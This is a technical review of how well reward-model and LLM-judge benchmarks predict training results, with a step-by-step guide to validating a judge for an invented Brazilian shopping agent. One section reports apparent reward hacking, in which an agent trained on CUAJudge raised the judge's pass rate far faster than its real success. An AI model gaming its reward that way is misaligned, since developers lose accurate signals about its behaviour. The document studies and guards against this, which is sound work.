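There is good evidence that a judge's benchmark score predicts how well it selects answers in best-of-N sampling. Li and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between judges' scores on VL-RewardBench and the accuracy of the answers they selected on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images. The correlation may be inflated, since some VL-RewardBench items come from MMMU-Pro.

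Malik and colleagues ran a larger test with RewardBench 2. They drew 16 answers to each prompt from one language model, Tülu 3 8B SFT, and had 113 reward models choose among them. The prompts came from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87. Many of the 113 were variants the team had trained itself, and they ranged from weak to strong. A high correlation is easier to get across such a range than among a few leading models.

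The results were different when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT with PPO. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. RewardBench 2 scores identified the reward models that trained it poorly, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good results, close to the 60.3 average of a comparable model trained with DPO. Within that range, the scores would have been little help to a developer choosing a reward model.

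Some high-scoring reward models did much worse in training because they were built on a different model from the one being trained. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, often failed to improve Tülu 3 8B SFT, even though both models descend from the same base model. Results also fell when a reward model had been trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of downloading the top scorer.

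Frick and colleagues chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. Each reward model scored 16 answers per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, across 8,000 prompts, and the team used its rankings to train a copy of Llama with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare anonymous chatbots, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' answers.

Five of the trained copies scored higher than the original model, and four scored slightly lower, within the margin of error. The 340-billion-parameter reward model produced the lowest-scoring copy, and InternLM2-7B-Reward produced a better copy than the 20-billion-parameter version from the same family. Across the nine reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes.

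Accuracy may still be useful despite this result. All nine reward models were near the top of RewardBench, where small differences may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than skill. With only nine models, chance is also an unlikely explanation only for correlations stronger than about 0.67 in either direction. In the same experiment, accuracy on a different set of pairs, labelled by Chatbot Arena users, was the best predictor of the votes. The correlation reached 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave most weight to each reward model's weakest categories. They suggest that a language model in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak, so a high average does little to prevent this.

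| Benchmark scores | Compared with | Result | Tested on agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | Best-of-N on exam questions with images | Correlation above 0.9 | No |
| RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 on seven text tests | Correlation 0.87 | No |
| RewardBench 2 | PPO training | Identifies poor reward models only; lineage matters | No |
| RewardBench | Votes after DPO training | Negative correlation among nine top models | No |
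| FC-RewardBench | Best-of-32 on tool calls | Average correlation 0.84 | Yes, mostly single calls |

The positive and negative findings mostly concern different uses of reward models, so they conflict less than they seem to. In best-of-N sampling, the reward model judges outputs from a fixed language model, much as it does in a benchmark. In PPO, the outputs change as the language model learns, so the reward model has to judge behaviour that no benchmark contained.

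There is very little evidence on agents in training. Wan and colleagues' study, described below, used three judges as rewards, and the judges ranked in the same order by training results as by F1 on AgentRewardBench, OmniGUIRewardBench and CUAStepBench. With only three judges, the two orders would match by chance one time in six.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which output scores higher, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this spread with reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the outputs a language model is likely to produce.

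Suppose a language model produces four answers, A to D, equally often, and A is the best and D the worst. Two reward models score them as follows:

| Answer | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.48 | 0.1 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 83% |
| Reward variance | 0.000125 | 0.0875 |

The first reward model ranks every pair correctly but gives both answers nearly the same score. The language model gets almost the same reward whatever it writes, so each training step changes it very little.

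Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the time that training needs to raise the reward by a given amount. The limit grows in proportion to:

1 / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

The second reward model's variance is 700 times larger, so the minimum time is about nine times longer with the first, other things being equal. This is a lower limit, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning. It doesn't guarantee useful learning either, because a reward model that gives bad answers much higher scores than good ones also has high variance.

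The proof relies partly on an earlier result that low reward variance makes the gradient small. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are also small, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins.

They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate reward model can succeed if, for example, it scores one excellent answer far above the rest, even if it misorders all the others. The proof uses a simplified language model in which every possible answer has its own adjustable number, whereas real models share parameters between answers.

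Their third result is that the best reward model depends on the language model being trained. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one model's typical answers but nearly identical scores to another's. This could help explain why lineage mattered in the PPO experiments, though Malik and colleagues did not show that low variance in scores was the cause.

Razin and colleagues report that experiments with text models of up to 8 billion parameters, including some experiments that used GRPO, support the theory. In some cases, training with a high-variance substitute reward model worked better than training with the true reward. GRPO should partly fix the problem because it divides rewards by their spread within each group, but it can't create a difference when all the rewards are equal.

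None of these experiments used agents, but the same difficulty arises for an agent that gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If it succeeds 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, 43% of groups of eight attempts will contain no successes. The agent can learn nothing from those groups, even if the outcome judge is perfect.

### Training agents with a judge instead of rules

Wan and colleagues compared computer-use agents trained with four different rewards: OSWorld's own rule-based evaluation, SeekJudge, CUAJudge and OS-Themis, which also divides judging among several model roles. They started from two open models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and trained separate copies for Chrome, the presentation program Impress and operating-system tasks.

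The table shows the agents' success rates on test tasks, in percent, averaged over the three kinds of task. Success was measured with the rules for every agent, whatever reward it was trained on.

| Reward used in training | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 22.9 | 30.2 | 26.5 |
| SeekJudge | 28.0 | 31.6 | 29.8 |
| CUAJudge | 24.5 | 25.1 | 24.8 |
| OS-Themis | 22.5 | 25.6 | 24.1 |

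Agents trained with SeekJudge scored an average of 3.3 points higher than agents trained with the rules, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points for variation between repeated training runs. The margin doesn't account for the choice of tasks, and there were only 12 to 24 tasks of each kind for training and testing. Most of the lead comes from UI-TARS. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the agent trained with SeekJudge scored 2.5 points lower than the one trained with the rules on operating-system tasks.

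It is surprising that training with a judge could beat training with rules on a test scored by rules. Overfitting may be part of the reason. The Qwen agents trained with rules succeeded on 56.2% of their training tasks, compared with 48.9% for those trained with SeekJudge, but did slightly worse on the test. SeekJudge's graded scores may also help when all the runs in a group fail. But they can't be the whole explanation, because in a separate experiment on Impress with UI-TARS, training with a version of SeekJudge that returned only pass or fail reached 35.9%, compared with 30.4% for training with rules.

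SeekJudge wasn't fully independent of the rules either, because Wan and colleagues used about 1,000 rule-labelled runs from the same environments to tune the formula that turns its ratings into a reward. Without that tuning, the Impress result fell from 38.8% to 36.5%, still 6 points higher than with the rules. Developers may therefore be able to use such a judge where no rules exist, though the evidence comes from one agent in one program.

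Wan and colleagues say theirs is the first study to replace an environment's built-in rules with a model's judgement and compare the two. Earlier methods such as ZeroGUI and WebRL therefore don't show whether judges train agents as well as rules do. WebRL labels a web agent's runs with a reward model trained beforehand. It creates new tasks in response to the agent's failures, but it doesn't update the reward model on new kinds of failure that appear during training.

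### When the judge's pass rate rises faster than success

During training, Wan and colleagues recorded two verdicts on every run, one from the reward in use and one from the rules. The table shows how many percentage points each pass rate rose over 75 training steps for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Reward used in training | Rise according to that reward | Rise according to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 16.0 | 16.0 |
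| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 |

A developer who watched only CUAJudge's verdicts would have seen the agent's pass rate rise 30 points during training, but it rose only 5 points under the rules. CUAJudge's pass rate was 7.4 points below the rules' before training and 17.7 points above it by the end, so at least 17.7% of the final runs passed CUAJudge but failed the rules. The rules may have wrongly rejected some successful runs, but that is unlikely to explain the 25-point change in the gap.

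Reward hacking would produce this pattern, and a test before training would have missed it because CUAJudge looked slightly strict at that point. SeekJudge's pass rate also rose 4.2 points more than the rule-based pass rate.

OS-Themis shows that a strict judge can limit the problem and still not train a good agent. The judge passed fewer runs than the rules did throughout, and most of the rise in its pass rate also appeared under the rules. Yet the agents trained with it had the lowest average test score.

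### Adding rewards for single steps

An outcome reward treats every step in a run alike. If an agent opens the right file, wanders through three menus and then finishes the task, GRPO reinforces the wandering along with the rest. Shang and colleagues correct for this by adding a second term from their step judge:

learning signal for a step = outcome advantage + 0.5 × process advantage

The outcome advantage comes from OSWorld's scripts. The process advantage is how many standard deviations the step's score is above or below the average for all steps in the group's runs. If a successful run has an outcome advantage of 1, a useful step with a process advantage of 1 gets a signal of 1.5, and a wasted step with a process advantage of −1 gets 0.5.

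This design limits the damage from judging errors. In the example, training would discourage a good step only if the judge scored it more than two standard deviations below average. Smaller errors change only how strongly the agent learns the step. The protection disappears when all eight runs fail, because the outcome advantages are then zero and the judge's step scores alone determine what the agent learns.

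Shang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on tasks in Chrome, Impress and the spreadsheet program Calc. The table shows the average success rate over three runs, in percent.

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 22.6 |
| Outcome reward only | 30.4 |
| Outcome reward and SeekJudge's step scores | 31.4 |
| Outcome reward and Shang and colleagues' step scores | 34.5 |

The new step scores raised the result 4.1 points above that from outcome rewards alone, with gains in all three programs. Judging by the percentages, there were about 140 test tasks, so a difference this size could still be chance. The paper also gives single-run results, such as 40.6% for the new method, but for every method in every program these are higher than the three-run average, so the averages are safer to rely on.

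If the gain is real, step scores can help without being very accurate. Fewer than a third of the steps this judge flags on CUAStepBench are actually wrong, yet the agent trained with it did better than the one trained without it.

Wan and colleagues had mixed results with step scores. Adding the average step score to the reward for the whole run raised UI-TARS's success rate on Impress from 33.6% to 38.8%. Also giving each step its own score lowered UI-TARS's average over the three kinds of task by 3.4 points and barely changed Qwen3-VL-8B's. The effect on individual combinations of agent and task ranged from a 10-point loss to a 10-point gain. The judge also supplied the outcome reward in these experiments, so no script limited the effect of its mistakes.

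## How to test a reward model in a setting no benchmark covers

A team can test a reward model in a new setting by collecting a few hundred outputs from its own agent, having people label them, and comparing the labels with the reward model's scores. The result applies only to that agent and those tasks, but that is what the team needs to know before it starts training. The most common way to get a falsely good result is to adjust the reward model on items later used to test it.

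The steps below use the example of an invented company in São Paulo that is building an agent to shop online for people who write in Portuguese. The company wants an LLM judge to decide from screenshots which runs succeeded. All the figures about the company are made up.

### Decide what the score is for

What people have to label depends on how the judge will be used. If it will rank several attempts at a task, people label the better attempt in each pair, and the team measures pairwise accuracy. If it will pass or fail single runs, people label each run, and the team measures precision, recall and the false positive rate. If it will give credit for individual steps, people have to label each step, which takes much longer.

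A good result for one use is weak evidence that a reward model will suit another. For example, a judge that scores every Portuguese answer too high can still rank those answers correctly.

The São Paulo team wants to train its agent on runs that the judge passed, so it needs a pass-or-fail test for the judge. It decides in advance that at least 80% of the passed runs must be real successes. If it chose the threshold after seeing the result, it could easily persuade itself that the result was good enough.

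### List the differences from published tests

The team then writes down how its setting differs from the closest published suites. M-RewardBench includes Portuguese, but only in chat answers translated from English. CUAVerifierBench has web runs with screenshots, but one small agent produced them all. Neither suite measures how well a judge checks a Portuguese request against a Portuguese shop page.

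Each difference could cause a low score, so the team can also use the list to decide which comparisons to prepare. Here the obvious comparison is between Portuguese and English instructions.

### Collect runs from the agent itself

A judge's error rates depend on which model's answers it is judging. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark two models' answers to biology exam questions. Fiedler scored the judge by its recall minus its false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 on those from Gemma 3 12B.

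Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. But when Fiedler corrected the judge's verdicts using the same error rates for both models, Gemma appeared 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

The same problem occurs with agents. Rosset and colleagues checked the judges that come with two web benchmarks. Both judges passed about a quarter of the failed runs by the small agent Fara-7B, but 49% of those by an agent built on GPT-5. The researchers used their own verifier, not people, to decide which runs had failed, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a team that tests its judge on labelled runs from a weaker agent could badly underestimate how many of its own agent's failures the judge will pass.

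The team also has to choose between translated and native requests. Translating an English set is cheap and gives every item an English version for comparison. But translated requests leave out things that only local users ask for. A Brazilian who wants trainers in size 38 needs roughly a European 40, and a judge that doesn't account for this may pass a run in which the agent bought a European 38.

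The São Paulo team starts with real requests from Brazilian users and translates them into English for the comparison. This keeps the local details and gives the team matched versions of each request.

### Label the runs without showing the verdicts

Before anyone labels a run, the team needs written rules for what counts as a success. The rules should cover cases such as an agent buying the right shoes from a different seller, or adding a warranty that nobody asked for. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled successful, and counted 8 of them as failures under those researchers' rules. In one, the user asked for an item pictured with a desktop screenshot, and the agent chose one with a mobile screenshot.

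Practice also helps annotators. The outside annotators for CUAVerifierBench first worked through 10 runs with known labels. Two people then labelled each benchmark run, and a third settled disagreements.

Annotators shouldn't see the judge's verdict until they have given their own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers' labels shifted towards a language model's suggestions, although experts may be less easily swayed. Looking again after seeing the verdict can still help annotators correct oversights, as it did for Rosset and colleagues, but the team should keep the first labels and report the judge's agreement with them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges as a flaw that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict.

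The annotators also have to know the language as the users write it. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* describes a dialogue judge built for five languages but compared with human ratings only in English. The survey also warns that people can misjudge text in an unfamiliar dialect, so the São Paulo team hires Brazilians rather than anyone who reads Portuguese.

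Labels from a language model cost far less than human labels, so a team could afford thousands of them. But the labelling model may make the same mistakes as the reward model being tested, and the test would then count those mistakes as correct. It is safer to have a model flag doubtful human labels for another person to check. That person should also recheck a random sample of the unflagged labels, because the model won't flag errors it shares with the human labellers.

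Tests against human labels can miss errors in a similar way. *AltRA-Test* (2026) points out that a judge that repeats the annotators' errors appears to agree with them. If the judge and the annotators both overlook the delivery date in small print, the test can't detect the mistake.

Software can also corrupt good labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a report on systems that review contracts and code, describes an import program that marked a clause as compliant whenever its record lacked a certain phrase, even if the reviewer had described a violation in a comment. An automatic optimiser then deleted correct tax rules from an agent's prompt because they disagreed with the false labels. Reading a few dozen stored labels beside the annotators' comments would probably catch such an error.

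### Keep some tasks for the final test

The team now has 600 labelled runs. It uses 200 to write the judge's prompt and choose its pass mark, and doesn't look at the other 400 until it has finished making changes. It splits the runs by task, so that all attempts at the same purchase are in the same set.

The split by task matters because judges can learn the training questions as well as how to judge. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on maths and multiple-choice questions. Nearly all of the judges were less accurate on new questions than on new answers to the training questions.

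Adjusting a judge's prompt can overfit it to the examples used, just as training can. Wahi adjusted the prompt of a judge that rates code from 1 to 5 until its scores exactly matched the reference on 80% of a small subset. With the same prompt, the judge matched only 51.9% of the full set of 54 code directories. The full set includes the subset, so if the subset had 15 items, as most of Wahi's report states, the judge matched only about 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

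Overfitting may not explain the whole gap. Senior engineers scored the 15 directories, but a model tuned to their scores labelled the other 39, so both the items and the source of the labels changed. A result from only 15 directories also has a margin of error of about 20 points. Even so, publishing only the 80% figure would have greatly overstated how often the judge gives the right score.

In Wahi's experiments, having the judge write its reasons before its score helped most, raising exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, while four rounds of changes to the scoring instructions did not improve agreement. But the gain is five more directories out of 54, and only three more than with the original prompt. All six rounds used the same 54 directories, so the best round's score is probably slightly inflated.

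*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports a similar adjustment. Its judge had a false positive rate of 43%. Adding one sentence that asked for conservative judgements raised the judge's kappa with the human majority from 0.40 to 0.48. A team that makes such a change should confirm it on items that weren't used to write the sentence.

A held-out set must also be big enough to be informative. Most of Wahi's held-out sets had four to eight cases, so one case moved the score by 12 to 25 points. He skipped the held-out set for suites with fewer than 20 cases and relied on other checks.

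### Check that the verdicts are stable

If a judge compares two outputs, the team should test every pair in both orders and report how often the verdict changes. The shopping judge evaluates one run at a time, so the team instead applies it twice to the same items. Rosset and colleagues found that their verifier's kappa with human labels ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 with identical prompts, so a gain of a few hundredths after a prompt change may be random variation.

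The team should also count verdicts that its software can't read. In one of Wahi's early tests, an optimiser replaced the judge's scoring instructions with a placeholder, and the judge stopped producing scores. The software silently recorded a 3 each time. That 3 happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real scores, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken prompt.

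### Results for the shopping agent

The São Paulo team finally runs its judge on the 400 held-out runs:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 84 | 20 | 104 |
| Failed runs | 36 | 260 | 296 |
| Total | 120 | 280 | 400 |

Precision is 84 out of 120, or 70%, with a margin of error of 8 points. Recall is 84 out of 104, or 81%, and the false positive rate is 36 out of 296, or 12%. The judge grades 86% of the runs correctly, but a judge that failed every run would get 74% right.

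Even the top of the precision range, 78%, is below the team's 80% minimum, so the team shouldn't train on the passed runs yet.

An overall figure doesn't tell the team what to fix, so it breaks the results down by type of task, length of run and type of error. The breakdown by error is the most useful here:

| What went wrong | Failed runs | Passed by the judge | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
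| Wrong size, colour or model | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| Over the price or delivery limit | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| Agent stopped before finishing | 150 | 4 | 3% |
| Extra item in the basket | 6 | 3 | 50% |

In most of the false passes, the agent bought nearly the right thing. The overall rate of 12% is low mainly because half the failures are unfinished purchases, which are easy to spot.

Length needs its own check because it can stand in for quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) cites a dataset on which a rule based only on answer length matches the labels better than the judge does. Many of the unfinished shopping runs probably hit the step limit, so the team should compare its judge with a rule that fails every run that hits the limit. If the judge does hardly better, it adds little beyond that rule.

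### Is Portuguese the cause?

To find out, the team gives the judge the same 400 recorded runs with the user's instruction, and any of the agent's text that the judge reads, translated into English. The screenshots and labels stay the same, so the two versions differ only in the translated text.

Suppose the judge now passes 18 failed runs instead of 36, because it corrects 22 of its false passes and makes 4 new ones. The false positive rate falls by 6.1 points, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 9.4. If the judge still passes 84 successful runs, its precision rises to 82%. The judge evidently has trouble with the Portuguese instructions, so the team should translate them before judging or try a judge that is stronger in Portuguese.

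If the false passes hardly change, the instructions aren't the problem, but the Portuguese text in the screenshots still could be. To check, the team would have the agent do the same tasks with English instructions on an English version of the shop, and have people label the new runs. The agent may succeed more often in English, which would raise precision even if the judge were no better, so the team should compare false positive rates for each type of error. If the judge does better on the English pages, it probably needs the page text in a form it can read more reliably, such as a transcript with a translation. If it does no better, it is missing product details in both languages, and the team should improve the choice of screenshots and give the judge a checklist of size, colour and price rather than change the language.

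More false passes in English would suggest that the translation lost information, such as the fact that 38 is a Brazilian size. The team should then keep the Portuguese instructions.

Because the team used the 400 runs to choose a fix, it needs newly labelled runs to measure how well the revised judge works.

### Too few of the rare failures

The judge passed three of the six runs in which the agent put an extra item in the basket. With so few runs, its true false positive rate for this error could be anywhere from 12% to 88%. Even if the judge had caught 10 such failures out of 10, it could still miss up to 31% of them. It would have to catch 60 out of 60 to lower that limit to 6%. The team can't ignore this error just because it is rare, since training can make it common if the judge rewards it.

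Collecting 60 natural examples would take about 4,000 runs at the current rate. A person can instead construct them by completing ordinary purchases and adding an unwanted item to each. Constructing wrong-size examples takes less work, because a tester can keep a successful run and change the instruction. If the agent bought size 38 and the instruction now asks for 39, the run is a failure. This works only if the judge doesn't read the agent's reasoning, which would still mention size 38.

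*Time to REFLECT* (2026) uses constructed failures to test judges of research agents. Each judge scores a verified run and an altered copy, and is correct only if it gives the original a higher score. The paper reports results by type of failure, which shows weaknesses that an average could hide.

Constructed tests also need unaltered runs. In *C2-Faith* (2026), which tests whether judges can find faulty steps in written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best detection rate but also flagged 29.6% of the unaltered items. For the shopping judge, the team can also reword the instructions of successful runs without changing their meaning and use those runs as controls. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* found that judges usually keep their verdict after harmless edits like these, but often also keep it when the meaning has changed, so the test needs both kinds of edit.

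Natural failures are still needed because nobody can think of every mistake in advance. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tested judges on real students' maths solutions, and even the strongest judge misgraded more than a quarter of the solutions by two points or more. The most common fault was misjudging how serious an error was, often by giving partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. A team that wrote its own wrong solutions might not have included a case that exposed this. Constructed failures also don't occur at natural rates, so the São Paulo team reports them separately and leaves them out of its precision figure.

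### When the labels go stale

The labels describe the agent as it was when it produced the runs. Suppose training teaches the shopping agent to finish its purchases, so the 150 unfinished runs disappear from the failures, while the other kinds stay in the same proportions. The judge would then pass 32 of every 146 failures. Its false positive rate would rise from 12% to 22%, even though the judge hasn't changed, because the remaining failures are harder to recognise.

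Singh and colleagues measured a similar effect when they trained three models as judges in three ways, using maths answers from older and weaker models. All nine judges were less accurate on answers from newer and stronger models, and retraining on the newer answers raised accuracy by up to 7.6 points. Their judges compared pairs of answers, so the loss in accuracy could be quite different when judging agents.

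Old error rates also distort the team's estimate of the agent's progress. The usual correction is:

success rate = (pass rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

If the judge passes 45% of the runs after a round of training, the true success rate works out to 48% with the old error rates but 39% with the new false positive rate of 22%. The correction can also fail when it is based on few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of four corrected rates for one catalogue were below zero because one of the judge's error rates depended on only three labelled items. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an interval that accounts for both the size of the labelled set and the number of new verdicts.

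The São Paulo team therefore labels new runs after every round of training. With 100 new runs that the judge passed, it can measure a precision of about 70% to within 9 points. It mixes in some runs that the judge failed, both to keep the annotators from guessing the verdicts and to check whether the judge has started rejecting good runs. If precision has fallen below the minimum, the team stops using the judge's passes as training data until it has revised the judge.

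You can update a trained judge without starting again. Singh and colleagues gave their three older judges further training on newer answers, and two of them did almost as well on those answers as judges trained on them from scratch.
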